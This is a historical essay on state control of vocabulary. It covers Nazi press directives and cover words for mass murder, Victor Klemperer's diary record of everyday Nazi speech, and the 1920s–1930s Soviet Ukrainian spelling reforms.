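The word "Slavic" was to disappear permanently. The party claimed that the peoples it described, among them the Croats, were mainly of Germanic origin and did not want to be Slavic. It also said that "Slav" was not a racial concept but reflected national attitudes. Its practical reason was that enemies could use the word to unite these peoples against Germany under slogans such as "Pan-Slavism". The party defended this removal as a correction of fact, much as a biologist might tell people to stop calling whales fish, but the biologist's reason would hold even if whales had no political importance.

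The remaining entries are smaller.

| Expression | What speakers had to do | Kind of change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ostmark" (annexed Austria) and "Altreich" (Germany before its expansion) | Drop both, except now and then in statistics | Removal | They kept alive divisions among Germans |
| "America", for the enemy | Say "USA" or "North America" | Removal of one sense | The other American countries were not the enemy |
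| "Far East" | Say "East Asia" | Removal, with a substitute | The term reflected the British Empire's view of the world and not that of Japan, Germany's ally |
| "RAF" | Say "British air force" | Removal, with a substitute | Britain was trying to make the initials feared |
| "Battle of the Atlantic" | Say "the battle to destroy British supply shipping" | Removal, with a substitute | Churchill had coined it, and it gave a false picture of where the fighting was |

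Some of these orders are harmless or even sensible. "USA" is a more accurate name for the country than "America", and many writers in free countries now also prefer "East Asia" to "Far East" because "Far" assumes a European point of view.

Two other orders of 1942 narrowed the use of words in Germany's favor. On 21 March the party ordered that only Germany be called "Reich" (the order is translated in the online collection German History in Documents and Images). The stated reason was envy of the British, who had used the word "Empire" to make scattered possessions look like a single state. The new Germany was to appear equally unified, so other countries could be called states or nations but not "Reich". Taken literally, this would have ruled out *Frankreich*, the ordinary German name for France.

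On 8 May the magazine newsletter told editors to use "propaganda" only in a positive sense and only for what Germany produced, according to the German Propaganda Archive's *Zeitschriften-Dienst*. They were to call enemy propaganda "agitation" or "incitement". The order combined narrowing with revaluation. If editors had complied, they could not have used the word to ask whether German newspapers were as dishonest as British ones.

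### Obedience and its limits

The linguist Rolf Glunk titled his 1966 study *Erfolg und Mißerfolg der nationalsozialistischen Sprachlenkung* ("Success and Failure of Nazi Language Control"). The orders contain good examples of the failure.

The note on "propaganda" was a reminder. Its writer complained that phrases such as "propaganda lies" and "propaganda mill" still appeared regularly, nine years after Goebbels had founded a ministry with "propaganda" in its name. A likely cause, which the writer also mentioned, was that freelance writers did not receive the confidential newsletter and so could not know the rule. Editors had to catch the forbidden phrases in their manuscripts. Secrecy hid the government's role from readers, but it also kept the new usage from many of the people who were supposed to spread it.

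Officials did not always follow the orders either. In February 1943 they used the same newsletter to ask magazines to praise the "willingness to sacrifice" of people at home as well as at the front. The January 1942 guidelines restrict the word "sacrifice" shortly after praising the Hitler Youth for teaching it. Both texts are translations, and the German may have used related words instead of "sacrifice" itself. But the distinction was clearly hard to keep up, because the regime had used the idea of sacrifice too much to reserve it for the army.

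Attempts to replace foreign words did badly as well. Doerr mentions *Feinsehrohr* ("fine-seeing tube") for *Mikroskop* and *Gangwerk* ("motion work") for *Maschine*, but Germans still use the original words. Nazi officials went on using foreign words that suited them, such as *liquidieren* and *total*. In July 1942, when Germany was at war with Britain and the United States, the party noted that a few hotels and shops still had signs such as "Tea-Room" and "English spoken". It wanted the signs removed only where this would take little material or labor, and left the decision to local officials. The party added that it was not starting a campaign against foreign words in general.

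We can't infer from these examples how often the orders failed, because officials wrote reminders when people disobeyed, while an order that everyone followed would leave no trace except a missing word. The evidence is also mostly from print. An editor who wrote "murder bands" at the office to keep his job could still say "partisans" at dinner, obeying the order without adopting the term. Victor Klemperer's notes on words such as "fanatical" and "heroism" in daily speech are better evidence that people adopted Nazi usage.

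Historians of the language have become more doubtful about the power of the orders. Scholl (2019), in *Für eine Sprach- und Kommunikationsgeschichte des Nationalsozialismus*, criticizes the picture of an almost all-powerful manipulation imposed on Germans from outside, which leaves out how people variously adopted, ignored or refused official usage. Maas, in *Sprache in der Zeit des Nationalsozialismus*, argues that twelve years were too short to affect German grammar, and that most of the new vocabulary vanished with the things it named. People also told jokes about the regime's favorite phrases, which Maas takes as a sign of how little hold the regime had on their minds. I think the jokes are weaker evidence than that, since people can laugh at a slogan and still act on it, and Maas himself warns against treating them as resistance.

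Maas also suggests that the opposite view was so popular after 1945 because, if Nazi words had been irresistible, ordinary Germans were victims of a gigantic indoctrination and had little to answer for. Hagemann's 1948 foreword likewise attributes Hitler's rise and the support for his regime mainly to its methods of propaganda, and adds that nothing could better refute the idea that the German people shared the guilt. Hagemann is therefore more reliable on the content of the orders than on their effects.

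### Cover words for murder

The orders about "sacrifice" and "party" were meant to shape what the public said. Officials used a second group of terms, which helped them organize the murder of millions of people without naming it.

The most notorious is *Sonderbehandlung*, "special treatment". Documents printed by the history site PHDN, in *"Special treatment" (Sonderbehandlung)*, show that the police defined the term for their own staff. On 20 September 1939 Reinhard Heydrich, the head of the security police, sent a telegram to Gestapo offices "to clear up all misunderstandings". He explained that some cases could go through the usual channels, while others required special treatment, namely execution. In February 1942 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, issued a secret order on workers from the East. It instructed officers to apply to the SS security headquarters for special treatment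 in especially serious cases, giving the person's particulars and the facts, and stated in the next line that "Special treatment takes place by hanging."

By 1943 the term "special treatment" had become too clear. Himmler had commissioned the statistician Richard Korherr to report on the progress of the "final solution of the Jewish question", itself a cover name for the murder of Europe's Jews. Korherr's *Statistical Report on the "Final Solution," known as the Korherr Report* (1943) has chapter titles such as "The Evacuation of the Jews", but page 9 referred to "special treatment". On 10 April Himmler's aide Rudolf Brandt wrote that the phrase was not to appear anywhere, according to the Beate Klarsfeld Foundation's *The Holocaust and the Neo-Nazi Mythomania* (1978). Brandt supplied the new wording and allowed no other.

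The corrected passage refers to the "transportation" of Jews to the Russian East. It lists 1,274,166 Jews as "sifted through" camps in one part of occupied Poland and 145,301 in another, as quoted in Holocaust Controversies' *Richard I didn't know Korherr* (2007). Those camps were killing centers. The correction was incomplete, because page 10 still contains a total for evacuations "including special treatment".

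The secret report disguised the facts even though it was written for Himmler, who had ordered the killing. He told the chief of the security police in a letter that the report would later be good material "for cover-up purposes", but that nobody was to publish or circulate it yet. So he was thinking of future readers who did not know the code.

The public saw very little of this vocabulary and was mostly told nothing. In February 1942 the magazine newsletter discouraged articles on the details of the "Jewish question" in the East, and two weeks later it banned that subject completely. That January, when rumors were spreading about the killing of psychiatric patients, it had told magazines not to deny the rumors directly but to praise Germany's medical research and care.

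The philosopher Hannah Arendt calls the instructions for this code "language rules" in *Eichmann in Jerusalem*, an account of the 1961 trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organized deportations of Jews. Killing, she reports, was called "evacuation" or "special treatment". Deportation was called "resettlement" or "labor in the East", but for the supposedly privileged Jews sent to the Theresienstadt ghetto it was a "change of residence". A Foreign Office official proposed a separate term, "radical solution", for letters to the Vatican. Arendt notes that "language rule" was itself a code name for a lie. When Eichmann went to show Theresienstadt to the Red Cross, his language rule was a false story about a typhus epidemic in Bergen-Belsen, another camp the visitors had asked to see.

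Arendt goes further and claims that the people who used the code knew what they were doing, but that its words kept them from equating their actions with what they had always known as murder.

Outsiders, such as a family who heard that their neighbors had been "resettled", understood the word in its ordinary sense, and the lie depended on that. If "resettlement" had changed its meaning for everyone, it would no longer have deceived anyone. Doerr makes a similar point, that these terms took on a new meaning while the old one stayed in use, and quotes the philosopher Berel Lang's proposal to call the practice by its old name, lying.

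Insiders did learn a second meaning of "special treatment", so in a limited sense the code created a new concept for a small group of people. A Gestapo officer who had read Heydrich's telegram applied the term to executions and drew different conclusions from it than from "murder". In Thomasson's terms, the two had different exit rules, the rules for what follows once a word applies. "Murder" leads to blame, an investigation and a trial, whereas under Himmler's order of 1942 "special treatment" led to an application with the prisoner's details.

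They did not necessarily lose the old one. On 22 April 1943, twelve days after Brandt's letter to Korherr, the magazine newsletter told editors to write about the "mass murder" at Katyn, where the Soviets had shot thousands of Polish officers. The regime's propagandists knew what mass murder was and expected readers to be horrified by it. They blamed it on the Jews, whom the regime was murdering at the time. Himmler's decision to drop "special treatment" also suggests that a euphemism could not separate an act from its reputation for long. According to Doerr, once too many people understood a cover word, it began to sound as terrible as the thing it stood for, and officials had to find another.

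Arendt may still be right that the words made the work easier. People who know that something is murder can find it a relief not to have to call it that in writing. But the documents show only what these people wrote, which isn't enough to establish how the words affected their thinking.

### The marks in the Nazi orders

The government wanted a monopoly on channels of information and came close in print. Radio was harder to control. Listening to foreign stations was a crime from September 1939, but according to USHMM, millions of Germans still listened to the BBC and others. Until November 1938, Jewish community newspapers also did not have to print the ministry's material, though the authorities forbade non-Jews to read them. The orders on words began years before the Nazi press dominated circulation, so licensing editors mattered more at first than owning the papers.

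The orders plainly suppressed alternatives, and just as plainly concealed that they had done so. The speakers' guidelines contain arguments, some of them clever, but these were for the speakers. The audience heard "murder bands" and never learned that anyone had weighed it against "partisans". Most newspaper style guides also tell writers which words to avoid, but without this concealment. A German magazine editor had to lock the instructions away, whereas the astronomers who redefined "planet" published the definition and the vote.

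Under the Editors' Law, the minister who gave the orders was not accountable for them, because he also controlled the roster, the association and the press court. Punishment varied. An editor could lose his profession, but the January 1942 guidelines set no penalty for a speaker who said "RAF", and none of these orders threatened ordinary people with punishment for using the old words in conversation.

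The orders on "party", "propaganda" and "special treatment" were fully self-serving, because each shielded the regime from a judgment that the usual words allowed. The order on "East Asia" was less so, because it pleased an ally but excused nothing. The same change is unobjectionable when writers make it freely. It was wrong in 1942 only because a government imposed it in secret on people who could not object.

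The Nazis emptied the vocabulary of race, on which they based their laws, of meaning. They hardly did this to "Reich" or "party", which were easier to apply after the orders than before. Maas observes that Nazi talk of "racial souls" and "racial attitudes" took away whatever rational content the term "race" had. The word orders did the same for reasons of foreign policy. Under them, Croats, whose government was allied with Germany, did not count as Slavs. In August 1943 the regime told magazines to stop using "colored", especially for East Asians, since Japan was fighting on Germany's side, and never to call Jews white. No stable test of race could have produced these answers, but a person's life could depend on which race officials said he belonged to.

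## Victor Klemperer's record of everyday speech under the Nazis

Historians often turn to Victor Klemperer, a professor of Romance literature in Dresden, for evidence of how Germans talked at home or at work. According to *»Unschuldige Wörter«?* (Berg, Gallas and Kalisky, 2023), he began to note in his diary how public language was changing, and what he himself heard, in the first weeks of Hitler's government. He kept this up until the regime fell.

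### A secret diary

Klemperer (1881–1960), a rabbi's son, had converted to Protestantism and fought for Germany in the First World War, but the Nazis counted him as a Jew. He lost his professorship in 1935, and the authorities later barred him from libraries. He escaped deportation only because his wife Eva was "Aryan" in Nazi terms, according to Times Higher Education. The couple had to live in "Jews' houses", where the authorities crowded Jews together, and he did forced labor in factories. At the Gestapo office he had to announce himself quickly as "the Jew Klemperer" or suffer for it, according to The American Interest's *Victor Klemperer and the Decay of Political Language* (2020).

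fluter's *Wort und Totschlag* points out that Klemperer would have been killed if the Gestapo had found such notes in a house search. During one search, an officer beat him on the head with a book by the Nazi ideologist Alfred Rosenberg and tore up Klemperer's notes on it without deciphering them. His friend Annemarie Köhler, a doctor in the nearby town of Pirna, hid the diaries, and he got them back in July 1945.

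Klemperer marked the remarks on language in his diaries with the letters LTI, for *Lingua Tertii Imperii*, Latin for "language of the Third Reich". The label mocked the Nazis' love of abbreviations and disguised the subject. After the war he turned this material into a book, *LTI*, published in English as *The Language of the Third Reich* (Klemperer, 2013). *Sprachkritik und Autobiographie* (Berg, 2023) describes how he spent weeks rereading the diaries and found that he could not separate the study of words from the story of his life. The book therefore mixes the two. It came out in September 1947 in 10,000 copies, and on New Year's Eve he complained that no bookshop had it and no newspaper had noticed it. It has since sold hundreds of thousands of copies.

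### "Fanatical", "heroism" and "System"

In Klemperer's record, the word that most clearly changed from criticism to praise is *fanatisch*, "fanatical". In the eighteenth century, according to Times Higher Education's *Twisted fanatics*, it described someone so closed to reason that they seemed mentally unbalanced. On 1 January 1935 Klemperer copied phrases from a New Year message by Viktor Lutze, head of the SA, the party's brown-shirted street fighters (entry reprinted in O'Malley, *Klemperer*). Lutze twice used "fanatical" as praise, for the SA's engagement and its sense of commitment. Klemperer noted that the message stressed believing without understanding.

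Lutze and an eighteenth-century critic of fanatics could have agreed that the word described people whom no argument would move. Only the judgment of such people had changed. Later, when the war was going badly, describing the fighting as "fanatical" became a way to cover up defeats.

The meaning of "heroism" narrowed under the Nazis. Klemperer complained that Nazi rhetoric always appeared in uniform and never in civilian clothes, because everything had to come from struggle and victory. After the defeat at Stalingrad in early 1943, the regime held a state ceremony for the Sixth Army and its field marshal, and claimed that many of the men had held out to the bitter end. Klemperer writes that they had in fact surrendered to avoid being slaughtered for a pointless and criminal cause. The regime made the false claim because giving up in order to live could not count as heroic.

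Klemperer himself kept using "heroism" in the wider sense. In May 1942 he wrote in his diary that his own heroism was to go on writing and to bear exact witness. His wife, Eva, refused to leave him even though he was Jewish, which no Nazi newspaper would have called heroic. He dedicated the book to her and told her she would know whom he had in mind when he spoke to an audience about heroism.

The Nazis called the parliamentary government of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy before Hitler, *das System*, and soon extended the name to the whole period from 1918 to 1933. Party papers boasted that the first Reichstag under Hitler, which discussed nothing and approved everything, had done more in half an hour than the old system had in six months. Klemperer thought the choice of word revealed the Nazis' contempt for reasoning, which people use to construct systems. The Nazis preferred truths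 that supposedly grew out of the blood of a race. They called their own system of government an "organization".

In the summer of 1935 a carpenter came to mend Klemperer's garden gate. He was sweating, and remarked that in the days of the System there had been nice open collars that left the neck free, whereas now everything was tight and stiff. As Klemperer heard it, the man was mourning the lost freedom of the republic, with the open collar as its symbol, while using a term of contempt for it, "the System", and was unaware of doing either.

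### "Aufziehen" and "organisieren"

The verb *aufziehen* literally means to wind something up, such as a clock or a toy. It can also mean to tease a person. By the early twentieth century, people used it for advertising campaigns that somebody had "set up" impressively, with a hint that they were more show than substance. A theater critic who said that an author had set up a scene on a grand scale meant that the author was a clever technician and not a real writer.

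The Nazis at first used the verb in this disparaging way. In 1933 their newspapers said Magnus Hirschfeld's Institute for Sexual Research had merely been dressed up (*aufgezogen*) as science, and praised the students who wrecked it. But on 30 June 1933 Goebbels used the same verb to boast that the party had set up a massive organization of millions of people, with folk theater, sport, hiking and singing. Later the government described its own propaganda before the vote in the Saarland as an action set up on a grand scale, which would have sounded like an admission a few years earlier.

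*Organisieren*, "to organize", was an ordinary political word long before the Nazis. In the 1890s, an "organized" worker in Berlin meant a member of the Social Democratic Party. The Nazis used the word constantly because they put everyone and everything into organizations. Even *The German Feline*, the newsletter of a society for the protection of cats, became a party organ. Klemperer could no longer contribute to the society because the newsletter excluded cats that lived with Jews.

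In 1936 a young mechanic did a tricky repair on Klemperer's car exhaust by himself, then said, "Didn't I organize that well!" Klemperer thought the man had heard "organize" so often that he couldn't think of a simple verb such as "do" or "fix". During the battle of Stalingrad, Klemperer asked whether he could still buy good soap, and somebody told him, "you can't buy it, you have to organize it." The word for disciplined collective effort had become slang for getting hold of things unofficially, and he heard this use many times afterwards.

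So speakers can change the meaning a regime has given a word. After the regime had spent ten years associating "organize" with discipline and obedience, shoppers used it for dealings on the black market. They needed no campaign, since each speaker only had to repeat a convenient expression that others already understood.

Klemperer goes further and calls the slang an unconscious criticism of the regime, since the word had taken on the shadiness of the Nazi organizations. That is harder to accept, because he admits that people who "organized" soap thought the word harmless and meant nothing by it. Someone could use the slang and still support the regime. Official usage also did not change, and "organic", the favorite adjective of Rosenberg and other believers in truths of the blood, kept its lofty associations. The slang shows that the regime did not control what the word came to mean, but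 it is weak evidence that the people who used it were against the regime.

### Repetition

In a passage quoted in The Independent's *What do Trump, Farage and Hitler have in common?*, Klemperer writes that Nazism "permeated the flesh and blood of the people" through single words, idioms and sentence patterns, which they heard a million times and adopted mechanically. He thought these had more effect than speeches, articles, posters or flags, which people took in consciously and could therefore resist. In the longer extract on the quotation site Quotewise, he compares words to tiny doses of arsenic, which people swallow without noticing and which seem at first to do nothing.

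On this account, an order to a newspaper matters mainly because of the repetition that follows it. Somebody hears "fanatical" again and again in praise of brave people, begins to use it the same way because it is the word at hand, and passes it on to others. He never has to accept an argument for fanaticism. The carpenter and the mechanic had surely never seen a press order, but they used the party's words without any prompting. The orders alone would not have changed how these men spoke, but repetition on that scale still needed a controlled press, so the two explanations go together.

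The most painful case in the book concerns T., a gifted young engineer from a poor family who had lodged with the Klemperers and become almost a foster son. T. saw the Nazis as just another workers' party, and told Klemperer that the fuss about the Jews was only propaganda. Some time later he laughed at a joke that the initials of the electrical company AEG stood for "all true Teutons", and was surprised that Klemperer did not. Soon after Hitler came to power, T. rang to invite the couple to dinner, and mentioned cheerfully that he had taken part in a "punitive expedition" (*Strafexpedition*) against some communists, with rubber truncheons and castor oil. Klemperer hung up. The term made him think of colonial troops surrounding an African village.

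T. had clearly adopted the politics as well as the word, so his case cannot show which came first. The term "punitive expedition" also faded quickly, despite repetition, because people no longer needed it once the police and the concentration camps had replaced such private raids.

Speakers who opposed the regime, or suffered under it, are a better test. According to Berg, Klemperer decided to write his study because the Nazi contrast between "German" and "Jewish", as two fixed and incompatible things, had entered the conversation and letters of people who were not Nazis. He also caught himself using the regime's language. At the end of his chapter on "organize", written about a year after the war, he asks who said only yesterday, "I must organize some tobacco for myself", and answers that he fears it was him.

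In January 1946 Klemperer finished his note on *aufziehen*, and the next day he attended a meeting of the Dresden Cultural Association. A dozen people, elected for their cultural credentials, were planning an art exhibition. One complained that many of the donated pictures were daubs. Another immediately replied that any exhibition in Dresden had to be set up (*aufgezogen*) on a grand scale. The Third Reich had ended eight months earlier, and their job was to help replace its culture.

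Both incidents are strong evidence that people picked up Nazi language without sympathizing with the Nazis, but much weaker evidence that the language poisoned their thinking. Klemperer's use of "organize" for getting tobacco doesn't seem to have softened his feelings about the Nazis, and by then that sense of the word was more a departure from Nazi usage than a part of it. Contrasting "German" with "Jewish" is more serious, because anyone who accepts that contrast has accepted a central claim of Nazi doctrine, whatever else he thinks of the party.

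### How far the notebook can be trusted

Klemperer was one man in one city, and he depended on the people he happened to meet and whatever he could still find to read. He based each of his word histories on a handful of examples. One of his examples of the neutral *aufziehen* comes from a 1935 German translation of a Japanese publisher's autobiography, which is not typical Nazi prose.

People also chose their words according to who was listening. Kämper (2000) quotes Klemperer's diary for 13 June 1934, which describes how strangers greeted each other with a stiff Hitler salute, talked cautiously at first, and stopped pretending once they felt safe. A Nazi phrase might therefore reflect habit, conviction or caution. The remark about collars was probably not caution, since a careful man would not have praised the republic's clothes to a stranger.

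The diary's great strength is that its entries are dated. Klemperer wrote his note on Lutze's message on the day the message was current, so later knowledge could not have influenced it. The book is less reliable evidence. In the summer of 1945 Klemperer noted in his diary that Germans were still using "fanatical" as praise, but in the book he wrote that this use disappeared with the regime. Both statements may be right, because he made them some months apart, but each time he generalized from what he had noticed recently.

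He also left out most of his material. The scholar Kristine Fischer-Hupe counted about 170 words and expressions that appear in the diaries but not in the book. Berg points out that *LTI* never mentions "special treatment", the police term for killing, and mentions "final solution" only in passing. Berg attributes this to Klemperer's wish to keep a balance between what the language did to everyone and what it did to Jews. A word's absence from the book therefore does not mean that he had not come across it.

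Politics also shaped the book. Klemperer wrote it under Soviet occupation, after joining the Communist Party, and in one passage he announces that the center of European intellectual life has moved to Moscow. He was less loyal in private, and his later diaries record the debasement of language in communist East Germany, which he labeled LQI, the language of the Fourth Reich.

Another weakness is that Klemperer deliberately did not trace words to their first use. In the summer of 1943 he worked night shifts mixing herbal teas with F., a former senior official at a district court. F. objected that the Nazis might not be to blame for *aufziehen*, since he had heard and read it in a neutral sense around 1920. Klemperer did not remember that, and added that there was nearly always an earlier use to be found. *Übermensch* ("superman") is much older than Nietzsche, and he later found *Untermensch*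 ("subhuman"), a word the Nazis were proud of, in a novel by Theodor Fontane. He thought a word came alive only when a group or the public took it up and kept using it.

Klemperer's principle is sensible if the question is who made a word common. But it doesn't answer F., who disputed whether the word had changed under the Nazis at all. Settling that requires knowing how people used the word before 1933, and Klemperer had only his memory against F.'s. The evidence for the slang sense of "organize" has the same gap, since Klemperer first heard it around the time of Stalingrad, but soldiers or others may have used it for years before then.

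Counting words in digitized newspapers from before and after 1933 could help with *aufziehen*, at least in print. It would help less with "fanatical", because a count does not distinguish praise from blame. In a 1960s discussion among critics and linguists, recorded in *Sprachwissenschaft und Sprachkritik*, a speaker named Schöne doubted that frequency studies were much use to critics of language, because each case has to be judged in its context.

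Other people collected Nazi vocabulary at the time. Heinz Paechter, a German refugee in New York, published a glossary called *Nazi-Deutsch* with several colleagues in 1944. The linguists Eugen Seidel and Ingeborg Seidel-Slotty gathered examples in the 1930s, though their *Sprachwandel im Dritten Reich* ("Language Change in the Third Reich") came out only in 1961. These collections help to check whether Klemperer's observations were unusual, but they draw mainly on print, so Klemperer is still almost the only source on everyday speech.

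### Are words guilty, or only speakers?

The best-known book on Nazi language in West Germany was *Aus dem Wörterbuch des Unmenschen* (roughly "From the Dictionary of the Inhuman"), a 1957 collection of essays on suspect words by Dolf Sternberger, Gerhard Storz and Wilhelm Süskind. Pegelow Kaplan (2011), in *Macht und Geschichte der Wörter*, treats it as a document of the early Federal Republic. Kämper (2000), in a study of the playwright Bertolt Brecht, finds in it the idea that the language itself was guilty. Brecht, as a Marxist, thought that the speakers were guilty, a view linguists began to insist on only in the mid-1960s. Klemperer's *LTI* had no West German edition until 1966, according to Berg (2024), in *Victor Klemperers „LTI“*.

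One of those linguists was Peter von Polenz. His main example in *Sprachkritik und sprachwissenschaftliche Methodik* is *bis zur Vergasung*, literally "until gassing", a crude German expression for doing something until one is sick of it. A student might say he had practiced French verbs *bis zur Vergasung*. The poet Hans Magnus Enzensberger had written that, twenty years after Auschwitz, one could hear the phrase on every suburban train, and he saw this as evidence of the state of the country.

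Von Polenz noted that a dictionary of slang had traced the phrase to soldiers in 1925, and that reference works had used *Vergasung* since at least 1884 for turning coal or other fuel into gas. He then compared similar expressions, such as "to the boiling point", "to white heat" and "to evaporation". In all of them something changes its state under strain, and none refers to killing. He concluded that the *Vergasung* in the phrase and the *Vergasung* of the death camps were different words that happened to sound alike.

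He also asked people what they meant right after they used the phrase. They had either thought of nothing in particular or meant something like "completely, until you've had enough". When he asked about the murder of the Jews, they reacted with disbelief, shock or offense. He held that nobody may attribute the association with the murders to speakers who don't have it. He still advised against the phrase because a listener might make the connection, but he meant this as a warning about misunderstanding, not a charge against the speaker's character. In the discussion afterwards, the chairman, Walter Höllerer, objected that the community's shared awareness should count as well as the individual speaker's feeling. Von Polenz had already partly conceded this by warning about how listeners might understand the phrase.

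Von Polenz had little patience with the wider habit of suspecting words. The critic George Steiner had asked how *spritzen*, "to spurt", could recover a sane meaning after the Nazis had used it about Jewish blood. Von Polenz replied that this method could cast suspicion on hundreds of words merely because Nazis had once misused them. People had blamed the fashion for abbreviations on the Jews, then on the Bolsheviks and finally on the Nazis, though every modern language needs short new words. He also thought the critics were wrong to search the talk of clerks and commuters for traces of inhumanity, because the seduction had come from above, in the grand speeches and writings of ideologists.

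Von Polenz does not mention Klemperer, but his rule applies to the carpenter who mended the garden gate. Klemperer heard contempt for the republic in the carpenter's phrase "in the days of the System", but said himself that the man didn't realize it was there. Perhaps for the carpenter it was just the name of a period, as "Victorian" is for many people who have no opinion of Queen Victoria. He remembered a comfortable collar from that time, and if the phrase made him feel any contempt, it was not enough to spoil the memory. Klemperer's tobacco example also supports von Polenz, since nobody could infer a Nazi outlook from it.

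Klemperer could reply that asking speakers proves little, because his claim is about effects they do not notice. That is fair, but if what people say about their own words cannot count against the claim, it needs other evidence in its favor, such as a difference in how they judged or acted. The notebook has a few such cases, T. above all, but T.'s new friends and new politics explain his conduct at least as well as his new words do. "Fanatical" in Lutze's message is stronger evidence, because the praise was open and Lutze meant it.

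### The marks in everyday speech

The government's near-monopoly of print explains why the same words reached everybody. Mechanics, carpenters and engineers also spread the regime's vocabulary in places no ministry controlled. This helped the regime, because listeners had less reason to be wary of them than of Goebbels.

Punishment had little to do with most of these changes. Klemperer risked harm at the Gestapo office if he failed to call himself "the Jew Klemperer", but no comparable rule made the mechanic say "organize" when he could have said "fix". It was dangerous to call the SA "fanatical" in the old, insulting sense, but only because any open contempt for the SA was dangerous.

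The Nazis also did little to conceal the change. Lutze praised fanaticism in a public message, and anyone with an old dictionary could have seen that the word's meaning had changed. If people didn't notice, it was because they had got used to it. A change can go unnoticed without anyone hiding it, and if Klemperer is right that words can act like tiny doses of arsenic, it can still do harm.

The new senses of "fanatical", "heroism" and "System" were self-serving, since each protected the regime from criticism or discredited the democracy it had destroyed. *Aufziehen* let the government describe its own propaganda without sounding dishonest. But the slang sense of "organize" was also self-serving, since it let ordinary people deal on the black market without calling it that. Most readers will forgive them, because they were short of soap and had no power to make anyone else use the word. A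 self-serving change of meaning therefore seems objectionable mainly when powerful people make it.

The word the Nazis came closest to making meaningless was "historical". According to Klemperer, they applied it to every speech by Hitler, even those that repeated earlier ones, and to harvest festivals, a German racing car's victory and the opening of each new stretch of motorway. They also called meetings between Hitler and Mussolini historical, even when the meetings changed nothing. The word still sounded grand, though they would apply it to any event, however trivial.

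The lack of accountability was worst for the people whom the words attacked. Defenders of the Weimar Republic could not argue in a newspaper that it deserved a better name than "the System", and Klemperer could answer only in a notebook that might have got him killed if it had been found. In the summer of 1945 he wanted his own side to have power over language, and wrote that somebody should set up an antifascist language office. But he was furious about an Allied order to hand in all Nazi writings, because he needed them for his research. The language office would also have suppressed alternatives, but if those writings had stayed in libraries, people could have seen what it was removing and argued about it. By January 1946 nobody was imposing the verb *aufziehen* any longer. Its past was a reason to think twice about using it, but anyone at the exhibition meeting could have objected to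 it or gone on using it.

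## The rewriting of Ukrainian dictionaries in 1933–1935

Between 1925 and 1935 the government of Soviet Ukraine reformed written Ukrainian twice, in nearly opposite directions. The same ministry issued both sets of rules, under the same ruling party. If the first reform was acceptable, nothing the two had in common can by itself explain what was wrong with the second.

The Russian Empire banned most printing in Ukrainian until 1905, and by the 1920s Ukrainians lived in four countries and spelled their language in several ways. From 1923 the Soviet government promoted the local languages of its republics, partly because many people distrusted the Bolsheviks as a Russian party. As a result, schools and offices in Ukraine needed agreed spellings, and engineers and doctors needed Ukrainian words for things that most of them had written about only in Russian.

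### A reform prepared in public

In July 1925 the education ministry appointed a commission of linguists, writers and teachers to expand the short spelling rules of 1921. The next year it printed 2,000 copies of a draft and sent them to readers inside and outside Soviet Ukraine, as Karunyk (2017) describes in *The Ukrainian Spelling Reforms, Half-Reforms, Non-Reforms and Anti-Reforms*. Fifty-five scholars discussed the draft at a conference in Kharkiv, then the capital, in May and June 1927. Three of them came from Galicia, a Ukrainian region under Polish rule. A single newspaper published more than sixty articles and reviews on the subject during the conference, according to *Righting the Writing* (Horbyk and Palko, 2017).

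The delegates rejected the more radical ideas, including a switch to the Latin alphabet. Their hardest problem was how to spell foreign words. The Ukrainian letter г sounds roughly like an English "h", while ґ is a hard "g". Galicians used both letters and softened the "l" in foreign words, as in *kliasa* for "class". Easterners, who had learned Russian at school, mostly avoided ґ and wrote *klasa*. The conference voted 26 to 10 for ґ but only 22 to 20 for the soft "l". In the end it compromised, so that words from Greek followed the eastern habit and words from other European languages followed the Galician one. Writers now had to know where a word came from to spell it.

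Mykola Skrypnyk, who headed the education ministry, signed the rules in September 1928 according to Karunyk, or a year later according to Horbyk and Palko. The Ukrainian Academy of Sciences accepted them in March 1929, and the Shevchenko Scientific Society in Lviv did so in May. Lviv was then in Poland, outside Soviet control, so the society's acceptance is good evidence that Galicians found the compromise tolerable.

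The Academy's Institute of Ukrainian Scientific Language, founded in 1921, was meanwhile compiling dictionaries of technical terms. In 1927 it had 227 people working on 33 of them. It asked teachers, doctors and librarians to collect words from bakers, potters and blacksmiths, and its botanical dictionary of 1928 used plant names from 164 villages. Hojsak (2025) explains in *"Repressed" specialized vocabulary of the Ukrainian language* that most of the dictionaries were subtitled "project" because the compilers expected usage to determine which terms would last. For example, they offered three native words for the line that cuts an angle in half and let readers choose.

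All this happened in a one-party state, and official compulsion and political aims were present from the start. By the mid-1920s, people who argued too strongly for separating Ukrainian culture from Russia were already in trouble. Skrypnyk made the new spelling compulsory in schools and publications, so teachers who disliked the letter ґ had to teach it anyway. His motives were partly political, since he hoped to gain influence over Ukrainians in Poland, and many of the linguists wanted to make Ukrainian more distinct from Russian.

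### The directive of 1933

The arrests came before the new rules. In 1930 the authorities tried 45 Ukrainian intellectuals for belonging to an alleged conspiracy, the Union for the Liberation of Ukraine. Hryhorii Kholodnyi, the head of the dictionary institute, and seven of its other leading members were sentenced, most of them to prison. Horbyk and Palko report that the police also arrested some 30,000 teachers and other educators. The government dissolved the institute and moved its work into a new Institute of Linguistics. The party then attacked Skrypnyk, who lost his posts and killed himself in July 1933, while famine devastated the Ukrainian countryside.

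Skrypnyk's successor had by then appointed a committee to inspect work on "the language front". The campaign's leading figure was his deputy, Andrii Khvylia, a journalist and party propagandist who called in print for the destruction of "nationalist roots" in the language. Khvylia then chaired a new spelling commission, which acted on a party directive. No public discussion followed. In its decree of 5 September 1933 (translated in Jenkala 2007), the ministry praised the new rules for ending the "artificial segregation" of Ukrainian from Russian and said the old ones had steered Ukrainian toward Polish and Czech "bourgeois culture".

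Horbyk and Palko broke the spelling codes down into individual rules and compared them. They found that about 250 of the 400 rules in the 1929 code (about 60 percent) survived. The losses were heaviest in the rules on foreign words and proper names.

| Rules of 1929 | Total | Kept | Altered | Cancelled | Left out without comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan words | 33 | 10 | 2 | 11 | 10 |
| Proper names | 22 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 9 |

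Horbyk and Palko admit that the exact figures depend on what one counts as a single rule, but Khvylia's commission clearly kept most of the basic rules of 1921, which people had been using for years, and targeted the newer and less familiar ones. For foreign words and names, the new rules effectively required copying the Russian spelling. The commission removed ґ from the alphabet, although the letter also occurred in native words such as *gudzyk*, "button". It even changed the sample sentences, dropping quotations from disgraced authors and adding some from Lenin.

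### The bulletins

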